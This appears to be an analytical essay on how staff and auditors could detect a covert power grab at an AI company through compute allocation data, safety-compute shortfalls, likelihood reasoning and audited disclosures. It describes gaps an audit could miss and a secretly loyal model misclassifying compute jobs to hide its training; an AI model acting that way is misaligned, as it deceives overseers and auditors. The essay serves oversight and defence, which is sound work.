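software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI. If AI doubles research labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 46 percent. If compute doubles as well, progress doubles. Doubling labour also makes an additional research chip 46 percent more valuable, and the chip stays more valuable than before until research compute has doubled too. So a company whose AI makes its researchers more productive has a strong incentive to increase research compute in proportion. On this reasoning, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and much of the rest to the added compute.

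The incentive is weaker if each additional chip costs more than the last, as it may when the company has to divert chips from serving paying customers. But the best split still changes every time the models improve, which happens every few months at the leading companies, so an annual statement of priorities could be out of date well before the next one.

Anthropic's accounts are consistent with a large shift of this kind. According to Gan, serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest includes research, free users and the company's own use of its models. Because these figures are upper limits, the true change could be larger or smaller than 11 percentage points. But a change of 11 points would be more than four times the 2.5 percent of annual spending that a $1 billion training run would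 take. An employee comparing this year's split with last year's would be looking for a secret project among much larger ordinary changes.

### Changed plans, human work and commercial secrets

A company may also honestly decide that its earlier plan was wrong. When OpenAI moved its superalignment researchers into the wider research organisation, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating them might have been a mistake, partly because it set the two groups against each other. After such a merger, safety work may continue under a different budget line, in which case part of the shortfall in the old line is due to bookkeeping.

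Some safety work needs people more than compute. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Under the accord, as Gan describes it, internal teams make sure that safety controls work, independent auditors assess them and a board committee oversees the results. The accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. Anthropic separately plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems so they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. A company could put great effort into this work with little change in its compute records.

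Gan's economic model allows for such work. It assumes that half of a company's normal rate of learning about safety requires no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute that safety receives. If safety's share of compute falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, learning slows by only about 15 percent. Gan chose the one-half for illustration and did not measure it. The explanation fits some programmes much better than others, and it would fit OpenAI's superalignment shortfall poorly because that team's plan depended on very large amounts of compute.

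Secrecy is the most important innocent explanation for an unexplained use of compute, because it affects the information that staff lack. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessment to which Tadepalli responded, shows how much a company may withhold for commercial reasons. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A company that hides that much from readers of an assessment it agreed to will also hide things from staff who don't need to know them. Such secrecy commonly leads to closed projects such as OpenAI's o1.

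Anthropic's registration statement describes the company's compute as one pool, which it plans and assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". In a company that works this way, the records could lack a clear purpose for a block of jobs because nobody needed to write one down, rather than because someone hid it.

### Disagreement about the right safety share

Some staff will find the share of compute that a company gives to safety alarmingly low even if it matches what leaders promised. That is a disagreement about policy, and people who take the danger very seriously also disagree about the right share. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, that at least 25 percent of compute should go to safety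 work that outsiders can examine and at least 70 percent to serving customers. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), also arrives at 25 percent, by analogy with nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. ptd calls that figure obviously insufficient for AI close to the level of top human experts.

The percentages in these proposals can't be compared directly, because some are shares of research compute and others are shares of the whole fleet. If a company used a third of its fleet for research, a third of its research compute would be 11 percent of the fleet, less than half of what the 25 percent proposals require.

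Gan's model helps explain why no single figure is right. It starts with a company that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and takes 18 months to progress from automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces every later danger, so knowledge gained early protects more of the period. The regulator in the model seeks the lowest chance of losing control of AI, while limiting how much service customers lose and how long each advance is delayed.

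The safety share then depends heavily on how much service the regulator is willing to take from customers. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the period and capability research keeps its 50 percent, safety's constant share can rise from 5 to about 15 percent. If customers give up about 69 percent, safety can have almost 46 percent. If the original split carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, raising safety's share to about 15 percent lowers that chance to about 58 percent. The 75 percent figure comes from an AI Futures Project scenario and is not Gan's own estimate.

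Gan mainly asks whether the additional compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each advance, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models and delays the benefits of better ones. In the main version of the model, the compute should come from customers alone if they can use at least 63.5 percent of the company's compute once the frontier research is finished. Below that threshold, some should come from capability research too.

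Plausible assumptions give different answers. With the 11.5 percent limit, for example, the compute should come from capability research, however much customers can use, if it already takes more than 64 percent of the total. Estimates put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute in 2024, above that threshold, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025, below it. So two executives who both wanted to reduce the risk could disagree sharply about whether to cut research.

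An employee looking for a hidden agenda should compare the allocation with what leaders said they would do. Leaders who openly give safety 5 percent of compute may be reckless, but they aren't hiding the allocation.

### Working out what a sign is worth

The value of a sign depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often the sign appears when there is a covert power grab divided by how often it appears when there isn't one. A sign that is equally common in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. The ratio enters the calculation through a standard rule of probability:

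odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Nobody has measured these frequencies for AI companies, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that one company in 1,000 has a covert power grab under way. Safety shortfalls occur at 60 percent of the companies with a power grab and 30 percent of those without one, a ratio of 2. Unexplained uses of compute occur at 50 percent of the companies with a power grab and 5 percent of those without one, a ratio of 10. The table applies these rates to 100,000 imaginary companies.

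| What staff find | Companies with a power grab | Companies without one | Chance of a power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet known | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Safety shortfall | 60 | 29,970 | 0.2% |
| Unexplained use | 50 | 4,995 | 1.0% |
| Both, if independent | 30 | 1,499 | 2.0% |

The shortfall doubles the estimated chance of a power grab, but only to 1 in 500, because innocent companies are so much more numerous that they account for nearly all the shortfalls. An unexplained use is much better evidence because it is rarer at innocent companies, but about 99 of every 100 companies with one are still innocent. Finding no unexplained use only lowers the chance from 0.1 percent to about 0.05 percent, because half of the power grabs in the example leave no such trace.

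The combined figure of 2 percent is based on treating the two signs as independent, meaning that within each group of companies, having one makes the other no more or less likely. This may well be false. If an innocent company starts an urgent confidential product, the project may take chips from the safety team and also look unexplained to outsiders. Suppose that 60 percent of innocent companies with an unexplained use also have a shortfall, instead of 30 percent. The two signs together would then indicate a 1 percent chance, the same as the unexplained use alone.

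Dependence could also increase the chance. Leaders planning a power grab might take the chips from the safety team because that would also weaken people likely to object. If 90 percent of power grabs with an unexplained use also involved a shortfall, the combined chance would be 2.9 percent. But careful leaders might give the safety team everything it had been promised to avoid attention, which would put the chance below 2 percent.

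The 5 percent rate for innocent companies matters even more, and it depends on how secretive the company is. At a company with many closed projects, an ordinary engineer might find an unexplained use of compute 25 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, making the discovery no stronger as evidence than a shortfall. At an unusually open company with an innocent rate of only 1 percent, the same discovery would raise the chance to nearly 5 percent.

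How the employee came across the work matters too. Suppose someone checks 20 closed projects at an innocent company, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking inexplicable. The search will turn up at least one such project about 64 percent of the time. An unexplained project found this way is much less surprising than one found by chance.

The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is the least certain number here. After seeing two independent signs, someone who started at 1 in 100 would reach about 17 percent, while someone who started at 1 in 10,000 would reach 0.2 percent. Two colleagues can therefore read the same records correctly and still disagree about whether to worry.

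### Should a shortfall count at all?

There is a good case for taking a shortfall seriously, even though a ratio of 2 makes it look almost irrelevant. A company's safety researchers are among the people most likely to discover that somebody has tampered with a model. For example, the superalignment team planned to run tests on deliberately misaligned models, which would have been close to the practice an auditor needs before looking for a secret loyalty. Researchers can't run many such tests without compute.

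A shortfall can therefore make a power grab more likely to succeed even if it is unrelated to whether anyone is planning one. Suppose a well-supplied safety team would catch half of attempts to build a secret loyalty into a model, and a poorly supplied team would catch a fifth. If the chance of an attempt is 1 in 1,000 in both cases, the chance of an attempt that escapes the team rises from 0.05 percent to 0.08 percent. The likelihood calculation doesn't include this added risk because it covers only what leaders are already doing.

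A shortfall also shows that a promise by the company's leaders did not bind them. Many safeguards against a power grab are also promises by leaders, such as a promise to consult the board before a large training run or to let several people review it. If leaders can abandon a compute pledge without consequences, staff have less reason to rely on those promises. A shortfall is more worrying when other checks weaken at the same time. After the superalignment team broke up, The Information observed that OpenAI's new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI's new safety committee consisted of Altman and three other directors, and these four made up half of the board the committee was supposed to advise.

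Broken safety promises may be evidence of commercial pressure, which nearly every AI company faces. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped its safety research. Semafor reported that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone. Anthropic similarly argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could end up less safe because the least careful companies would set the pace.

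If this pressure is as general as those executives believe, the example's rate of shortfalls at innocent companies is too low. Raising it from 30 to 55 percent would reduce the likelihood ratio to 1.1, and seeing a shortfall would then raise the estimated chance of a power grab only from 0.10 to 0.11 percent.

The reply is convincing about motives. A shortfall by itself is very weak evidence that leaders want to seize power, and staff who treated it as a sign of a plot would nearly always be wrong. But even when the cause is commercial pressure, the company has broken its promise and the safety team still lacks the compute. A shortfall is therefore a better reason to strengthen the company's checks on its leaders than to accuse them of anything.

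How leaders depart from a promise may be more informative than the departure itself. Anthropic published its policy change and the reason for it, so staff and critics could dispute both. OpenAI left the superalignment team unable to work out how much compute it was owed.

### What to ask about the missing or unexplained compute

Staff can learn more by finding out how a project fits into the company than by measuring it more precisely. They can start by finding out who approved it. A large project normally needs chips, money and engineers, so people in several departments have to agree to it, and some of them have their own budgets to protect. It is more worrying if one executive personally granted the compute outside the usual process and nobody else could refuse. One such grant proves little at a company where senior managers routinely approve extra chips between budget reviews, but repeated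 grants to the same closed project would be harder to explain.

Whether the board knows about a project is more revealing than whether most staff do, at least if the project is large enough to deserve the board's attention. Leaders can justify keeping a new product from most of their staff, since any employee might take the idea to a competitor. That reason is weaker for directors, who have a legal duty to protect the company's interests and are supposed to supervise its leaders. A director ought to be able to describe the project without asking the executive who runs it. The board's knowledge is less reassuring if the only directors who know are the ones who approved the work.

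A company can often state a project's purpose without revealing its details. METR's report on Anthropic is a good example of this kind of limited disclosure. METR could not publish most of the key evidence, but its agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A manager asked about a closed project could similarly say, for example, that it is a commercial model the company intends to release and that the head of security has reviewed it. OpenAI could have said that much about o1 without revealing how it worked.

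A refusal to name any purpose is more suspicious, though some legitimate secrets are hard to describe even in outline. METR found that a few of Anthropic's redactions were difficult to explain without revealing the sensitive information. In such cases, someone independent of the project should be able to examine it and confirm that its purpose is legitimate. This would apply Lifland's first condition, that compute is doing what the company claims, to a single project. The reviewer would need to look at the computing jobs themselves, since a manager can easily invent a plausible purpose.

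Staff can also check whether a divergence outlasts its stated cause, because most innocent causes are temporary. A late data centre eventually opens, a surge in demand passes or the company buys more chips, and a secret product either reaches customers or fails. Suppose that a divergence outlasts its stated cause at 20 percent of innocent companies and at 70 percent of those with a power grab. If the chance of a power grab was 1 percent after the discovery, it would rise to about 3.4 percent once the promised date had passed and the work was still running without a new explanation. Staff should track the number of chips as well as the percentage, because a project's percentage falls as the fleet grows, even if the project keeps all its chips.

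## Can published and audited figures show what staff cannot see?

An employee can learn from published figures how much compute a company gives to safety research, and a thorough audit could reveal a very large project missing from the company's records. Neither would reveal much about a small project, or about a large one that the records correctly describe as capability research. In 2026, Anthropic published the share of its compute that went to safety research during one week, and researchers proposed a way to audit all of a company's computing hardware. Outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic, though compute was not their main subject.

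### Anthropic's 6 percent

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic reported that safety work had used about 6 percent of its research compute between July 13 and July 20. Wheatley quotes the company as saying it measures compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic used a deliberately strict method, which excluded work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. The company cautioned that the share is a poor measure of its overall effort on safety, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. It described its measurements as prototypes and said that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks.

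A single week is also a small sample. One large safety experiment could double safety's share for a week while raising the year's average by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A big training run could briefly lower the share. Staff would learn much more from a year of weekly figures, which would show whether safety's share fell after a change of leadership or during a rush to release a model.

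The 6 percent is a share of research compute, not of all compute. If research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute, in line with one estimate for 2025, safety research got about 3.6 percent of the total. At the spending rate that You reports for the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion a year, safety research would get about $1.4 billion a year and all other research $22.6 billion.

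This kind of figure can reveal a shortfall. If Anthropic promised its staff 10 percent and then published 6 percent under the same definition, anyone could see the gap. But the figure is almost useless for detecting an unexplained use of compute, because a concealed project would most likely be in the other $22.6 billion, which the figure does not break down.

News reports differ on what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research. IT之家 gives it as safety's share within AI-driven research. If IT之家 is right, AI-driven research could have used as much as half of research compute, rather than about an eighth, because 12 percent of that half would account for the entire 6 percent that went to safety.

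IT之家's version is slightly more credible because its article appeared within a day of the disclosure and describes the method in detail, while EconoTimes published a short item five weeks later. But EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would want to know how much the agents already use. The 6 percent figure is safer to use because both reports agree on it.

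Anthropic also published figures on how it oversees its agents. One system checks an agent's actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. Another system looks at work that agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers.

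Judging by these numbers, Anthropic seems able to search far more agent activity than its staff could read. But the systems look for dangerous actions by agents, so a low rate of blocked actions offers little reassurance about the people giving the instructions.

### How a verified disclosure would work

A verified compute allocation disclosure is a regular public report of how a company divides all of its compute, checked by an outside auditor. Lifland proposed these disclosures in November 2026, as did Dean and Larsen, as a step towards slowing AI development, because a limit on research compute means little if nobody can check that a company is following it. Lifland described his confidence in the argument as medium, and Dean and Larsen said they were not very confident in any particular detail.

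Under Dean and Larsen's plan, a company first builds a database of every GPU-hour. The entry for each monitoring job also identifies the work that the job monitors.

The company then converts the hours to a standard chip, sorts the workloads into categories and estimates how much of the fleet was idle. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, the result looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share of fleet |
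|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also help to train models | 2% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen mark the 2 percent separately because it serves two purposes. Adding it to the 64 percent brings the compute that improves capabilities to 66 percent. The example happens to resemble Anthropic's disclosure, since research with little effect on capabilities makes up 5.9 percent of the research in the first and fifth rows combined.

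In the third step, the company would publish its compute shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its chip conversion rates, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. In the last step, an independent auditor would check the disclosure. Lifland would like governments to support the auditors, and considers the checking more essential than the publication.

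A complete set of shares has an advantage over Anthropic's single figure because the shares have to add up to 100 percent. Leaders would have to assign even 3 percent of the fleet to a category rather than leave it out, and an auditor could then ask to see what that compute was used for.

Dean and Larsen would also have the company describe a random sample of its projects outside capability research, perhaps 30 in each report. Larger projects would have a greater chance of selection. The chance that a sample includes a particular project is

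chance of selection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* is the project's share of the compute in its category and *n* is the number of selections. A project using 0.25 percent of the fleet would make up about 6 percent of the research with little effect on capabilities. A sample of 30 from that category would include it about 86 percent of the time. A project using only 0.01 percent of the fleet would have about a 7 percent chance of selection in one report, but the same 86 percent chance over a year of reports every two weeks, if each report used a new sample.

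The sample would therefore be good at finding small projects if they ran for a long time and the descriptions were honest. But it covers only research outside the capabilities category, because Dean and Larsen want to catch companies that pass off capability research as something else. An employee worried about a covert power grab would want the auditor to sample capability research too. The project using 0.25 percent of the fleet would make up only about 0.4 percent of that much larger category. Thirty selections every two weeks would still have about a 95 percent chance of finding it within a year.

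### What a 6 percent error would leave unresolved

An audit can miss compute in three ways. The company may leave it out of its records, run the work on machines outside the company, or record it in the wrong category. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong motive to evade the audit. They hope additional measures would limit the error to about 6 percent even then.

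For a company spending $40 billion a year on compute, a 6 percent error is $2.4 billion. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 137,000 H100s running all year. At five copies of a model per chip, they could run nearly 700,000 copies. An audit with that error could not rule out hidden work on this scale, though the error does not mean that anyone is hiding it.

Such an audit would probably detect an unrecorded attempt to build a separate frontier model, which would take roughly 10 percent or more of the company's compute while it ran. Lightly changing an existing model, training it substantially further, or running 100,000 copies of it as a private workforce would each use an amount of compute within the audit's margin of error.

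Frequent reports would help reveal projects that use a lot of compute in a short time. A $1 billion training run would be only 2.5 percent of the company's spending over a year, which is less than the 6 percent error. In a report covering two weeks, that error is about $92 million, so a project that cost more than that in two weeks should stand out. Frequent reports would not make a slow project easier to detect, because the same error could recur in every report.

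The amount of compute that an audit could not account for would also grow with the company. If Anthropic's spending rose fourfold in a year, a 6 percent error would amount to $9.6 billion of compute. Auditors would have to keep improving their methods, or the largest project they could miss would keep growing.

Even a perfect audit of the shares would miss a secretly loyal model if the company had recorded the model's training as capability research. The auditor could confirm the 64 percent figure without learning that part of that compute served one executive's private goals.

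Compute outside the company may be the hardest to find. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. An auditor who accounted for every chip at one of these companies would learn nothing about most of the world's supply. The leading companies may take a much larger share within a few years, which would leave less outside them.

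### When executives have to sign the figures

A formal disclosure could reveal something even before an audit. Dean and Larsen expect it to prompt a good deal of checking inside the company, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't lying. The figures would first appear in the safety frameworks that California requires, but Dean and Larsen want companies to move them as soon as possible to financial disclosures or to regulatory reports backed by serious penalties. They also want companies to state explicitly that they are not using outside compute or misclassifying capability research to get around the report.

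A board that had to vouch for the total would have a reason to make finance staff and cluster engineers compare their numbers, which they would not ordinarily do. Someone would have to explain any missing chips before the directors approved the report. This could expose a project that some employees were hiding from the chief executive, or one that the chief executive was hiding from the board.

Penalties would deter leaders less if they expected to seize power, since they might also expect to escape punishment. But these leaders could not prepare the disclosure alone. The finance chief, the engineers who compile the records and the directors who approve them would all risk their careers, and perhaps legal action, for a plan that might not benefit them. Leaders would have to deceive these people or persuade them to take part, and any of them could refuse or report the leaders.

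Checking the figures could also become a formality. Executives might only ask their subordinates to confirm them, and directors might rely on the executives. The check would be stronger if the auditor reported straight to directors who had no part in allocating compute.

### What outsiders can already examine

METR has examined Anthropic more closely than the public can, on several occasions and with different kinds of access. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, so METR (2026) could comment on the redactions as well as the argument.

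Anthropic's February 2026 report on risks from automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to review, but it relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and a staff survey. A reader who saw no redactions could easily have assumed that nothing important was missing. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shared some of the unpublished evidence with METR through other work, and METR did not judge whether leaving it out was appropriate.

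METR (2026) still publicly disagreed, concluding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that the survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. An evaluator equally blunt about a company's compute records would be very useful to staff who could not see those records.

According to a summary by Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment drew on access from August to October to internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

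Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take METR's word for much of this. The assessment was also about the speed of research, which an evaluator can judge without tracing every block of chips to an approved project.

Regular compute figures could inform the dispute over how much of the acceleration AI caused. Tadepalli credits much of the acceleration to added compute for experiments, whereas METR considered training compute. If Anthropic published its compute for experiments every month, both sides could check whether it had grown as Tadepalli expected. An employee could also check whether a reported increase had reached any team they knew.

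Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators who would do more than occasional assessments. They would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams and would monitor measures such as its compute allocation. This could become the closest thing to an audited disclosure. Its value would depend on whether the evaluators could choose which records to inspect and publish findings that Anthropic disliked.

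METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face break-in. The investigation concerned that incident, so it is no evidence that OpenAI's compute allocation matched its stated priorities. An incident gives outsiders a reason to inspect records that would otherwise stay closed, but a concealed project that caused no incident would give them no such reason.

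The White House accord will bring in more auditors, but it gives them no compute figure to compare with a company's records. They might examine compute if a company's safety controls included limits on compute use, or if they wanted to know whether monitoring covered the entire fleet. A company could satisfy the accord without an auditor ever accounting for all of its chips.

### Financial filings and technical checks

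Financial filings are a more reliable source for totals, because a company that misleads investors can face legal action. They show much less about what the compute is for. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. At a spending rate of $40 billion a year, that share would be at least $29 billion.

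A filing with only these broad totals would not reveal a project concealed within the $29 billion. Filings can be more helpful in explaining an oddity that staff have already noticed. Anthropic warns investors that it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. If staff found many rented machines mostly idle, such a mismatch would be a plausible innocent explanation, and they could ask whether the machines were unsuitable.

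Independent estimates of a company's computing capacity, such as those from Epoch AI, offer a rough check on the total it discloses. If a company disclosed a million H100-equivalents and outsiders consistently estimated two million, an auditor would have good reason to look for the rest. The estimates are too uncertain to expose a difference of a few percent, so they can reveal only very large omissions.

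Technical checks could reduce the auditor's dependence on the company's own records. Gan cites research finding that chip monitoring can verify rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can see whether a workload is training or inference. If a company reported no training in a data centre and the provider saw a month of it, the auditor would have reason to investigate without having read the company's code. But Gan also notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and a run that built in a secret loyalty would look like any other training to the provider.

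Governments do not appear ready to do this work at scale. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes collaborate on the technical capacity to verify AI development, and that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. States would design such measures mainly to check on each other, though they might also reveal a large secret project. A government that was part of a plot would have no reason to warn a company's staff.

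### Trade secrets, cost and definitions

Companies can reasonably object that compute figures would help their competitors. A sudden jump in the compute used for capability research might reveal that a company had started training its next model, and project descriptions could reveal more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, suggests giving the most sensitive measurements only to selected parties such as governments and outside auditors. The public could receive each broad category's share of compute, perhaps after a delay, while auditors saw the individual compute jobs.

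That reply works well for a regulator, but if only the auditor sees the details, staff have to trust that the auditor is competent and independent and will speak up. A reasonable compromise would let the auditor state publicly that it had examined every project above a certain size and found an approved purpose for each. This would reveal very little to competitors. Staff would also learn something useful if the auditor declined to make the statement or attached exceptions to it.

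Publishing audited figures may benefit the companies too. Dean and Larsen argue that it would let competitors and the public trust a company that said it was slowing down. A chief executive with no secret project could also easily reassure nervous staff this way. Innocent companies might still refuse because of the cost or commercial risk, so a refusal would be only weak evidence that leaders were hiding something.

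Cost is unlikely to be a decisive objection to audits at the largest companies. An audit programme costing, for illustration, $40 million a year would take 0.1 percent of a $40 billion compute budget. The demand on senior engineers' time might be a greater burden, especially if they had to explain thousands of ambiguous compute jobs every two weeks.

AI could do much of the sorting. To measure how much of its research AI performs, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator judged how automated each one was. Anthropic could compare a catalogue like this with its compute logs to find jobs that matched no listed task, although the catalogue would leave out any work that nobody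 had written down.

If the company has secretly trained its own model to be loyal to the chief executive, the model may misclassify the jobs that would reveal this, and a second copy would probably do the same. An auditor could instead use another company's model and have people check a random sample of its decisions. This would cost more but would not rely on the system under suspicion.

The definitions are also open to dispute. Dean and Larsen acknowledge having no crisp definition of capability research. They think the exact wording matters less than ensuring that compute outside the category cannot greatly improve capabilities. They also warn that published figures can mislead without anyone lying. Once a company has a target for its safety share, managers have a reason to call borderline work safety research.

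Relabelling would be easier to detect if a company kept its definition of safety work fixed and published any change to it. If its safety share of compute rose from 6 to 10 percent in the month it began counting work that also had another purpose, it could publish the share under both definitions for a while. Staff could then see how much of the rise came from compute moving to safety work.

Disputes about the boundary between safety and capability research matter much less when an auditor is searching for a concealed project. The auditor can ask who approved an experiment on honesty, what it produced and who can use the result without deciding which category it belongs to. The same questions apply to every large job in the log, including those that everyone agrees are capability research.
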